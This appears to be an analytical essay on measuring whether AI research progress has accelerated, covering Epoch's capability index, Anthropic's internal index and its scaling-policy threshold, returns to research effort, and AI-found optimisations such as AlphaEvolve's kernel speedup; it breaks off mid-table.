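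To look for a second break, we can fit a line to the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026. It rises 14.2 points a year, and the scores typically fall within about 1.2 points of it. The table compares some of these records, and two later ones, with the line:

| Model | Released | ECI score | Score on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.6 |
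| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, as scored in September | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | +0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, as scored in November | September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 | +3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

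Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, is about five months ahead of the trend line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, also place it above the earlier trend, but stress that it is one data point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched it on the ECI, according to Zvi's AI newsletter (*AI #195*). That makes a fluke less likely, but two models released within weeks of each other provide little evidence about the slope. In early December, Zvi still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model (*AI #197*).

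A similar question came up in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought an unusually large training run or a fluke explained the model's results better than faster research did. He proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases also beat the ECI trend. A line through the records up to March 2026 predicts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161.1 for Claude Fable 5. They beat these predictions by 2.3 and 1.4 points, which is within their scores' error of about 3 points either way.

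The index shows some signs of a smaller change from late 2025. The six records before October 2025 rise at 14.1 points a year and the seven from October 2025 to June 2026 at 18.3, a ratio of 1.3. If compute growth held steady, the ratio for software would be about 1.5. The difference in slope is about twice its standard error. That calculation treats the scores as independent, but they share many benchmarks. Moving GPT-5 to the later group lowers that group's slope to 16.7.

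So the public index does not yet show a clear second break. It shows a possible slight steepening since late 2025, followed by two unusually high scores in November 2026. The evidence is stronger on Anthropic's internal index, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

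### Breaks that faster research did not cause

Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, according to Globaia, a website that charts the data. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 in about two months. Combining scores from different editions can therefore create a bend. Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 from the summer and Claude Fable 5.2's 174 from November imply a rise of 27 points a year, almost twice the trend. If Claude Fable 5 had also gained 3 points in the newer edition, the rate would be 20 points a year.

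In November 2026, Epoch also changed the statistical method behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The change gives better-justified error ranges, and Bogaart and colleagues report that it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. However, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies a weakness that could affect the top of the scale.

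The index uses an S-shaped curve that never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. The analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score, and the choice of replacement is arbitrary. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, treating a perfect score as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while treating it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The other benchmarks dilute the effect on the final index, but the newest models get most of the perfect scores, so the choice could change the slope at the end of the series.

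Changing the mix of benchmarks can have a similar effect. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's separate mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index, a gap equal to about five months of progress. If Epoch added more mathematics tests, models like Astra would rise relative to others. Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times on random selections of benchmarks, and 95% of the resulting slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. Going from the bottom of that range to the top would look like a 1.5-fold acceleration.

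They also checked whether developers had inflated their results by training for well-known tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that companies advertise than on other benchmarks. The difference equals about a fifth of a year's progress and was not statistically significant. Such a gap would affect the slope if it grew over time, but not if it stayed constant.

Longer thinking raises scores without reducing the compute needed for training. OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computing power on each answer, set several recent ECI records. The Pro version outscored the standard one by 0.5 points for o3 in 2025, and later by 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. These differences are small compared with the error on each score. But if the gap really did grow, it added about 3 points a year to the trend in Pro scores between June 2025 and April 2026.

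More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose capability inside a company rises steadily by 14 points a year. If the company releases a model every six months, its newest public model is three months old on average. If it releases one every two months, the average age falls to one month. Switching to the faster schedule therefore raises the average public score by two months of progress, or 2.3 points, even though research has not sped up. This one-time gain looks like a steeper slope during the switch.

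Records have become more frequent. Reasoning models set five in the 11 months before GPT-5 and eight in the ten months from its release to June 2026. Epoch's April study drew a line between successive records and compared the curves day by day so that periods with more records would not count for more, and its main conclusions held.

Tracking the perplexity of base models over time would avoid some of these problems. Zvi reports that OpenAI has published such a series for its own models and suggested it as a measure of progress. A base model has been through pre-training only, so its perplexity does not depend on how long a finished model thinks or on which exams an index includes. Analysts would still need to know the training compute to separate better software from larger runs, and the series would not show any acceleration in post-training.

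## The acceleration Anthropic reported in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners because of its skill at breaking into software. Section 2.3.6 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, describes the company's first test of its own models for a trend break. Anthropic found that their capability had begun to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, and attributed the acceleration to human researchers.

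### An index of Anthropic's own

Anthropic used a modified version of Epoch's index, which it calls the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It uses the same statistical model and includes roughly 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data. But most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few models have results on both the internal and public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ones. Outsiders can copy the method but can't check the result, because they don't have the internal scores.

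The trend line includes only Anthropic's models. The company took each model's best score across its settings and kept only the models that beat all their predecessors. That left eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain. To estimate the error, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Anthropic's June score for Mythos Preview was 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. This interval is probably too narrow, because the random selections share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, refitting on 80% of the tests captures only about half of the sampling error. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty.

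### One model after the break

Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn and compared the slopes on either side, whereas Ho and colleagues had used their procedure to select the date of the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

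The later break gives a much higher ratio because Mythos Preview is the only model after it and came out just two months later. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later with the same score, the slope after the break would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9.

The published ratios are not enough to tell a faster trend from one unusually good model, because a single jump above an unchanged trend would produce much the same ratios. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were exactly on that line, a new line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would rise 2.3 points for two months of normal progress and 5.8 for the jump. That is 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old slope. A line that starts at Opus 4.5 and is fitted to both later models would rise 26 points a year, or 1.9 times the old slope.

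To check whether Mythos Preview was unusual, Anthropic refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time. This tested whether every new model had looked like a trend break when it appeared. Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models. The upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly.

The most dramatic interpretation came from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by a commentator on AI forecasting. Multiplying the two months since Opus 4.6 by the ratio of 4.3 gives 8.6 months of progress. But the scores the commentator read off Anthropic's graph showed a gain of about 8 points, or only six months of progress. The 5.8-point figure puts Mythos Preview about five months ahead of the line, which makes seven months of progress in two. The commentator worked out what would follow if the faster pace continued, but thought the jump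 was probably an outlier.

### Who or what caused the jump

Anthropic had a stake in the explanation for the acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for handling catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. If AI had caused the acceleration, Mythos Preview could have crossed that threshold.

The company's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who made the advances behind the new model. They said they had worked without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic did not describe the advances because the details were commercially sensitive, and it admitted that this evidence was the hardest to substantiate in public. It gave outside reviewers more detail. The card's section on external testing covers the model's abilities, but does not report whether those reviewers credited the advances to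 the researchers or to AI.

Anthropic's attribution to people also covers only "the gains we can identify", which leaves open what caused any others. Researchers can report whether an idea was theirs, but they can less easily judge how much longer the work would have taken if AI had not written some of the code.

Anthropic's second argument was that the rise up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that produced that model, so any AI contribution must have come from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research could appear only in later models. The slope test therefore measures past progress, although the threshold concerns what a new model will do next.

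The company also surveyed technical staff, who on average estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than 2x, because research also needs computing power. Doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. The commentator contrasts this with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a 4x gain would speed up progress by about 1.75x. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply that a 4x gain would speed it up by only about 1.3x. The survey was an informal poll on Slack, and METR later suspected that the answers were too high.

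Anthropic looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up only on positive claims, which could have biased the result.

The jump might have come from a larger training run, in which case there may have been no break in algorithmic efficiency. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi notes that Mythos is a bigger model than the Opus series and should therefore be above the trend. Its output costs five times as much as Opus 4.6's. If an AECI point is about the same size as a public ECI point, an old training recipe would gain 5.8 points from about four times the compute. The human advance that Anthropic credits might have been, as Zvi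 believes, a way to train a larger model successfully.

But the size of the training run is uncertain. Greenblatt speculated that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which the commentator notes is close to the industry's long-run trend. That could still have been a large increase for Anthropic. The company could have made its slope test much more informative by publishing the training compute of the models on its line.

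### Catching up with a frontier that did not bend

Ramez Naam thought the bend showed Anthropic catching up with its competitors rather than the frontier speeding up. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and concluded that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead.

Zvi reports that Greenblatt disputed that Naam's analysis was meaningful. The conversion between the two scales is open to doubt, since Anthropic had warned that they are not directly comparable. Naam said he had used a Claude model for the work, and Zvi noticed that the score for Claude 3 Opus, an older model, did not match the public one, though most of the other scores did.

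Later public scores support Naam's conclusion about the industry. Anthropic's next major model, Claude Fable 5, was close to the frontier's existing trend line on Epoch AI's index. But on Anthropic's internal index, the same underlying model was about as far above the company's old trend as Mythos Preview had been.

That does not settle whether research at Anthropic had sped up. Zvi accepted the comparison with other companies but thought Claude models should still be compared with earlier Claude models. If they had always scored relatively badly on the index and suddenly stopped, that was a real change for Anthropic. A company that was behind could use AI to double its pace of research without changing the trend at the industry's frontier until it overtook the leader. But a company that is behind can also speed up by adopting methods its competitors have already proven, so a bend in one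 developer's trend is weak evidence that AI caused the speedup.

Some outside evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was a large advance in at least one field. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, and the model was about seven months ahead of the trend on that index since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

### What later models showed

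Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about 1.0 point above the old line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi took this as further evidence that Mythos Preview's position was due to its size. The score is weak evidence on whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because staff had had access to an early version of that model for only about seven weeks. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, also stayed on the old line, and Anthropic (2026) judged that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

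The table gives the scores from the company's later system cards. Mythos 5 is the model behind Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, and the same is true of Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI score as first published | 95% interval | Score in the September edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 160.7 |
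| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 162.0 |

Mythos 5 was the first test of whether the faster pace would continue. It scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview after two months, or about 14 points a year, which is almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic argued in the June card that if each model were helping to build a better successor, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was. It was above the trend by a similar amount, so the line seemed to have shifted upward without becoming steeper.

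That comparison was weak by itself, because if the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the growth rate between them runs from about −16 to 44 points a year, which easily includes a doubled rate. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 difficult software tasks and also found its results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time and more information from Anthropic.

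Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, which complicated the explanation based on size. Anthropic did not see a further change of slope but called the picture "not conclusive". Although Opus 5 had the highest score, the company left it out of the slope calculation because its lead over Mythos 5 was too small to be statistically meaningful. Internal measures of AI-assisted research showed no sudden change with Opus 5 either.

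By September there was enough data for a better test. If capability had risen at twice the old rate after Mythos Preview, the frontier would have reached about 170 points when Mythos 5.1 came out. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, and even the top of its interval was 169. The calculation is approximate because Anthropic refits the whole index for each card, which had lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points since June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was probably a one-time event that moved the whole trend line upward.

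In the cards for all three models, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It based this finding partly on internal measures that it mostly keeps secret, and its confidence in the finding fell over the summer. Its August risk report mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration", and in September it said that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent speedup. It also believed that AI had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. The trend can therefore stay steady even if AI contributes substantially, because progress might have slowed without it.

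METR's review in the same card found that Mythos 5.1 did much better than other recent Claude models on a test of training a small language model quickly, but was below expert level on tasks that required more judgement. METR considered the training result consistent with an above-trend rise in some skills useful for AI research. It had received 212 benchmark scores and interviewed one Anthropic employee, but its task was to assess the model's abilities, not to check whether Anthropic had met its own threshold.

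METR's October assessment reportedly put growth on Anthropic's index since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which could still be consistent with a one-time jump. A jump of 5.8 points halfway through a year of evenly spaced data would raise the fitted slope to about 1.6 times the old one, even if the slope were the same before and after the jump. That could account for most of the reported acceleration. An analyst would have to fit the jump and the change in slope separately to find out whether the rest reflects a faster trend.

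## Correcting for more researchers and more computing power

An analyst can correct for added researchers and experiment compute by estimating how fast they have grown and how much that growth should have raised the rate of software progress. If the measured rate rose by more than that, something else contributed, possibly AI systems doing research.

### One measure of research effort

Research effort combines human researchers, experiment compute and AI labour, which is the work that AI systems do on research. These inputs have no common unit. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average their growth rates, weighting each input by its share of research spending:

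g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E + S_K·g_K

Here g_R is the log growth rate of research effort. L stands for people, E for experiment compute and K for the inference compute that runs AI labour. For each of these inputs, S is its share of spending and g is its log growth rate.

Spending shares are sensible weights if companies spend their money well. A company that wants the most research for its budget will shift money between inputs until an extra dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys. If salaries make up a third of that company's spending, 1% more staff raises research effort by about a third of 1%. If the company misjudges its needs, the shares reflect only what it believes each input is worth.

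An analyst could also subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. But companies have not published their research spending over time, and no existing price index suits AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

### The law of motion

The next step is an equation that links effort to software progress. In its simplest form, the rate of software progress depends on research effort R and on the level of algorithmic efficiency A already reached:

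g_A = θ·Rᵃ·A⁻ᵇ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures the response to effort: 1% more effort raises the rate of progress by a%. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find, because each 1% rise in efficiency lowers the rate of further progress by b%. (This b has nothing to do with the software term in the capability equation.)

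Taking logarithms gives ln g_A = ln θ + a·ln R − b·ln A. Over time, ln R rises at the rate g_R and ln A at the rate g_A, so

d ln g_A/dt = a·g_R − b·g_A

Growing effort pushes the rate of progress up, while progress itself pushes the rate down by using up the easier ideas. When the two effects balance, a·g_R equals b·g_A and software progress runs at a steady rate. Rearranging gives

g_A / g_R = a / b

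This ratio is the return to research. In Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the return is 1 if doubling all the effort ever spent on research doubles algorithmic efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. The return also helps determine whether a feedback loop can sustain itself.

The simple ratio is exact only when software progress is steady. If a company stopped hiring and buying chips, its researchers would still make progress the next year, and dividing that progress by zero growth in effort would give an infinite return.

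*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a less extreme case, the chess program Stockfish. It measures effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day. From 2013 to 2024, efficiency grew 55% a year and effort 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. Fitting the full law of motion to the same data gave a return of only 0.83.

Slow adjustment probably explains part of the difference. Under the law of motion, half of any departure from the steady rate disappears in about ln 2 / (a·g_R) years. Erdil and colleagues estimated a at 0.39 for Stockfish, which gives a half-life of about eight years, and their data cover only 11 years. Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network.

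Progress is not steady around a trend break, so analysts should estimate the return on researchers and computing power from the years before a suspected break, then use that estimate to predict progress after the break.

### What the input data allow

Cunningham and colleagues have collected the best available figures on research inputs. All of them have weaknesses:

| Input | Figure | Main weakness |
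|---|---|---|
| Staff at frontier laboratories | Up 2x to 3x a year | Includes staff who do no research |
| AI chips | Computing capacity up about 3.3x a year | Covers all AI chips, including those that serve customers |
| Researchers' salaries | About a third of the cost of developing a model | Dates from 2024 and may not hold for all research spending |
| Experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | A share of compute, not of spending |
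| AI labour | No published spending share | Companies keep it secret |

Suppose staff grow 2.5x a year with a weight of one-third, and experiment compute grows 3.3x with the remaining two-thirds. AI labour is left out for now. Growth in research effort is then

(1/3 × 0.92) + (2/3 × 1.19) = 1.10

or 3.0x a year. If software progress also runs at 3x a year, the return to research is 1.10 / 1.10 = 1.0. If it runs at 10x, the return is 2.30 / 1.10 = 2.1.

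Other plausible inputs make only a modest difference:

| Staff growth | Weight on staff | Effort growth | Return at 3x software progress | Return at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 1/3 | 3.0x | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 2x | 1/3 | 2.8x | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 3x | 1/3 | 3.2x | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.5x | 2/3 | 2.7x | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 2.5x | All | 2.5x | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The estimate of returns depends little on the weights given to staff and chips, because the two have grown at similar rates. It depends much more on the rate of software progress. Ho's 80% interval for that rate, from 2x to 50x a year, gives returns from 0.6 to 3.6.

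The figures also come from different periods. The 3x rate of software progress describes models from 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures start in 2022 or later. Dividing one by the other assumes that neither changed much between the two periods.

It's also unclear whose effort to count. A laboratory's staff may double in a year, but its researchers also read papers by academics and competitors. Chan and colleagues warn that a narrow definition of the field leaves out contributors in neighbouring fields, while a broad one includes people who don't contribute. In young fields, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller base. Suppose software progress of 3x a year drew on a worldwide community of researchers growing 1.5x a year. Counting labour alone, the return would be 2.7, compared with 1.2 if we counted only a laboratory whose staff grew 2.5x.

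### The bend to expect without AI

Suppose companies start building data centres faster, so that experiment compute grows 5x a year instead of 3.3x. Research effort then grows about 4x a year, and its log growth rate rises from 1.10 to 1.39. Once software progress settles at its new steady rate, its log growth rate will also be 1.26 times what it was before (a slope ratio of 1.26). Progress of 3x a year would become 4x, and progress of 10x would become 18x, with no contribution from AI.

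The slope ratio is the same in both cases because the return to research cancels out. So an analyst who doesn't know whether the return is 1 or 2 can still predict the bend, provided the return has not changed.

The timing depends on a, the response to effort. The table shows the slope ratio at different times after the change, for a value of 1 and for a value close to the one for Stockfish:

| Years after effort growth rises to 4x | Slope ratio if a = 1 | Slope ratio if a = 0.4 |
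|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.24 |

A sudden increase in effort, by contrast, speeds up software progress only temporarily. Suppose a company doubles its research effort overnight, perhaps by opening a huge data centre, and then goes back to expanding at 3x a year. If a is 1, software progress jumps from 3x to 9x a year, a slope ratio of 2. The slope ratio then falls to 1.2 after a year and 1.06 after two. An analyst with only a few months of data might mistake the jump for a lasting trend break.

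The possible steepening in Epoch's capability index since late 2025 implies a slope ratio for software of about 1.5. By the same calculation, effort growth would have had to rise from 3.0x to 5.2x a year to produce that ratio. That increase would be large but not absurd, so the index alone gives little reason to look for another cause.

The 2024 break is harder to explain by faster growth in research effort. Its software slope ratio is about 4.4, which would require effort growth to rise from 3.0x to nearly 130x a year. Even a ratio of 3 would require effort to grow 27x a year. Hiring and chip purchases did not grow anywhere near that fast. Reasoning models remain the likelier cause, and the law of motion cannot predict single inventions of that size.

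### Counting AI systems as researchers

The same formula can include AI labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems on its own programming work had grown 100-fold in six months.

Suppose AI labour accounts for 2% of research spending. If total research compute grew 3.3x a year, or 1.8x in six months, the compute used for internal coding grew about 180-fold in those six months, a log growth rate of 10.4 a year. With a weight of 2%, it adds 0.21 to the annual log growth rate of research effort. The other inputs, with a combined weight of 98%, add 1.08. Research effort then grows 3.6x a year instead of 3.0x.

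That is probably too much. If the share was 2% at the end of the six months, it was about 0.02% at the start, so most of the growth happened when AI labour had almost no weight. Using the share that applied at each moment reduces AI labour's contribution to about 0.04 a year, so effort grows 3.1x. The growth also can't continue for long, because another 100-fold increase would take the share past 100%.

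Both calculations leave out improvements in the models. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the quantity of AI labour by a quality term, and estimate that one more point on Epoch's capability index has the same effect as about 16% to 35% more AI labour. If the index rises 14 points a year, quality alone grows by 2.1 to 4.2 log points. If AI labour accounts for 2% of spending, this adds 0.04 to 0.08 log points to the annual growth of research effort. At 20%, it would add 0.42 to 0.84, and research effort would grow roughly 4.7x to 7x a year, even if the inference compute behind AI labour grew no faster than other research compute. However, the quality estimate is weak because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

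The spending share could also understate the value of AI labour. A company that increases an input 100-fold in six months had probably been using too little of it. During that time, an extra dollar spent on AI labour may have produced far more research than an extra dollar spent on salaries. If so, the weight on AI labour should be above 2%.

An analyst can do the calculation with and without AI labour. The result without AI labour is the trend break that human researchers and experiment compute should have produced. The difference between the two results estimates how much AI should speed up progress, but this estimate depends on a spending share that no company has published.

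### Published estimates of the return

Erdil and colleagues estimated the return to research in several areas of software. The best data were for Stockfish, with 255 measurements of efficiency and daily figures on effort. Because its developers' effort varied irregularly, Erdil and colleagues could estimate a and b separately. They found statistically significant evidence that more testing led to faster progress, but warned that causation could partly run the other way if developers work harder when an approach looks promising.

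That kind of evidence is rare. The same paper examined productivity in the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 yearly observations contained about as much information on a and b as three independent ones. The data were consistent with research effort having no effect. Data on AI companies could have the same problem. If staff, chips and efficiency all grow steadily, an analyst can estimate the return but not the response to effort, and that response determines how soon a bend should appear.

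For their other software estimates, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress in each area. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. With so little data, the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions, which is one reason the intervals are wide.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects several later estimates. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast efficiency doubles with how fast inputs grow, and put the return between 1 and 4. Davidson and Tom Houlden got 1.2 from image recognition in the same year, while Ho and Whitfill estimated returns for both image recognition and language models. Unlike the others, the paper's own estimate of 1.07 mainly concerns the efficiency of running models. It is a pooled efficiency growth rate of 0.92 divided by staff growth of 0.86,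 and it leaves out experiment compute.

| Source | Area | Return to research | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish chess program | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
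| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly running language models | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

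Most central estimates are between 0.8 and 2, and most of the intervals include 1. The estimates are not independent, because several use the same data on image recognition.

Ho argues that some of the estimates are too low because they assume software progress of 3x a year, and that using 10x instead should raise them several-fold. But in log growth rates, the increase is only a factor of 2.1, and it would be smaller if progress was slower in the years when researchers measured the inputs.

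The estimates could also be much too high, because they may include gains that came from growth in training compute rather than from research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows how much this could matter. If we count only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, efficiency rose 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 0.09 log points a year. Dividing that by effort growth of 1.10 gives a return of 0.08.

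### Whether labour can replace experiments

The weighted average works well when all the inputs grow at similar rates. It becomes less reliable if AI labour grows enormously while experiment compute does not. The result then depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a company increases its ratio of compute to labour when the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plentiful labour can largely replace scarce compute. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds research back. At zero, a company needs them in fixed proportions.

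Suppose AI multiplies the available labour by ten while experiment compute stays the same, and labour starts with a weight of one-third. The standard equation with a constant elasticity gives very different results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort from ten times the labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2x |
| 1 | 2.2x |
| 0.5 | 1.4x |
| 0 | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour would raise research effort by only 1.5x.

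Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data covered 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, the average wage, research compute and the cost of renting chips. They then tested whether companies used more compute per employee when compute became cheaper relative to wages.

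The main version of the model measures research compute in raw operations and gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee. By this estimate, the two are strong substitutes.

The alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, so it measures research compute by the number of frontier training runs that compute could support. This gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Although each operation got cheaper, training runs grew so much that the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that extra staff could not replace them.

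The model rules out a negative elasticity, so −0.10 is best read as zero. The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had more reliable data for the main version, but they point out that if that version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the result.

The figures for research compute are a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. A constant error would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would. The assumption also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments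 that each company can run, which is the quantity of interest in the alternative version.

The finding that labour and compute are substitutes is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which would make them weak complements. The alternative version gave an elasticity near or below zero in every check.

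This disagreement affects even the basic measure of research effort. If experiment compute grows 3.3x a year while frontier training runs grow 4.5x, the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run falls by 27% a year. If the weighted average uses that number and staff still grows 2.5x a year, effort grows only 1.1x a year. Software progress of 3x a year would then imply a return of about 11, far above any published estimate. Either researchers learn a great deal from smaller experiments, or much of the measured progress came from something other than research effort.

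Ho's essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small experiments but not at large scale. But Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could get around a shortage of compute by predicting large-scale results better from small tests, reducing the compute each experiment needs, or pursuing ideas that need fewer experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. The experiment could use AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A company could also ask its research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

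## Adding up the optimisations that AI systems have found

Comparing progress with research effort can leave some of the progress unexplained, but it can't show that AI was responsible. An analyst can also list the improvements that AI systems have found, convert each to a log gain, and compare the sum with the year's total gain.

### AlphaEvolve's 1%

AlphaEvolve, a programming system that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, writes many versions of a program, tests them and develops the best ones further. In May 2025, DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, this sped up an important kernel (a small program that runs one operation on a chip) by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

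Cutting training time by 1% gives a log gain of −ln 0.99 = 0.010. Software progress of 3x a year is 1.10 log points a year, so the saving equals 0.9% of a year's progress, or just over three days. Raising the rate from 3x to 4x a year would require another 0.288 log points a year, which is about 29 independent savings of this size. Doubling the log growth rate, from 3x to 9x a year, would require 109 such savings a year, or about two a week.

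AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speedup shortened training by only 1% because the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an instantaneous kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%.

Published sources give figures for two other gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of jobs on Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that predicts the next words so that a larger one can check several at once. It reported a gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating text.

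| Gain | Log gain | Days of progress at 3x a year | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, faster kernel | 0.010 | 3 | Training time |
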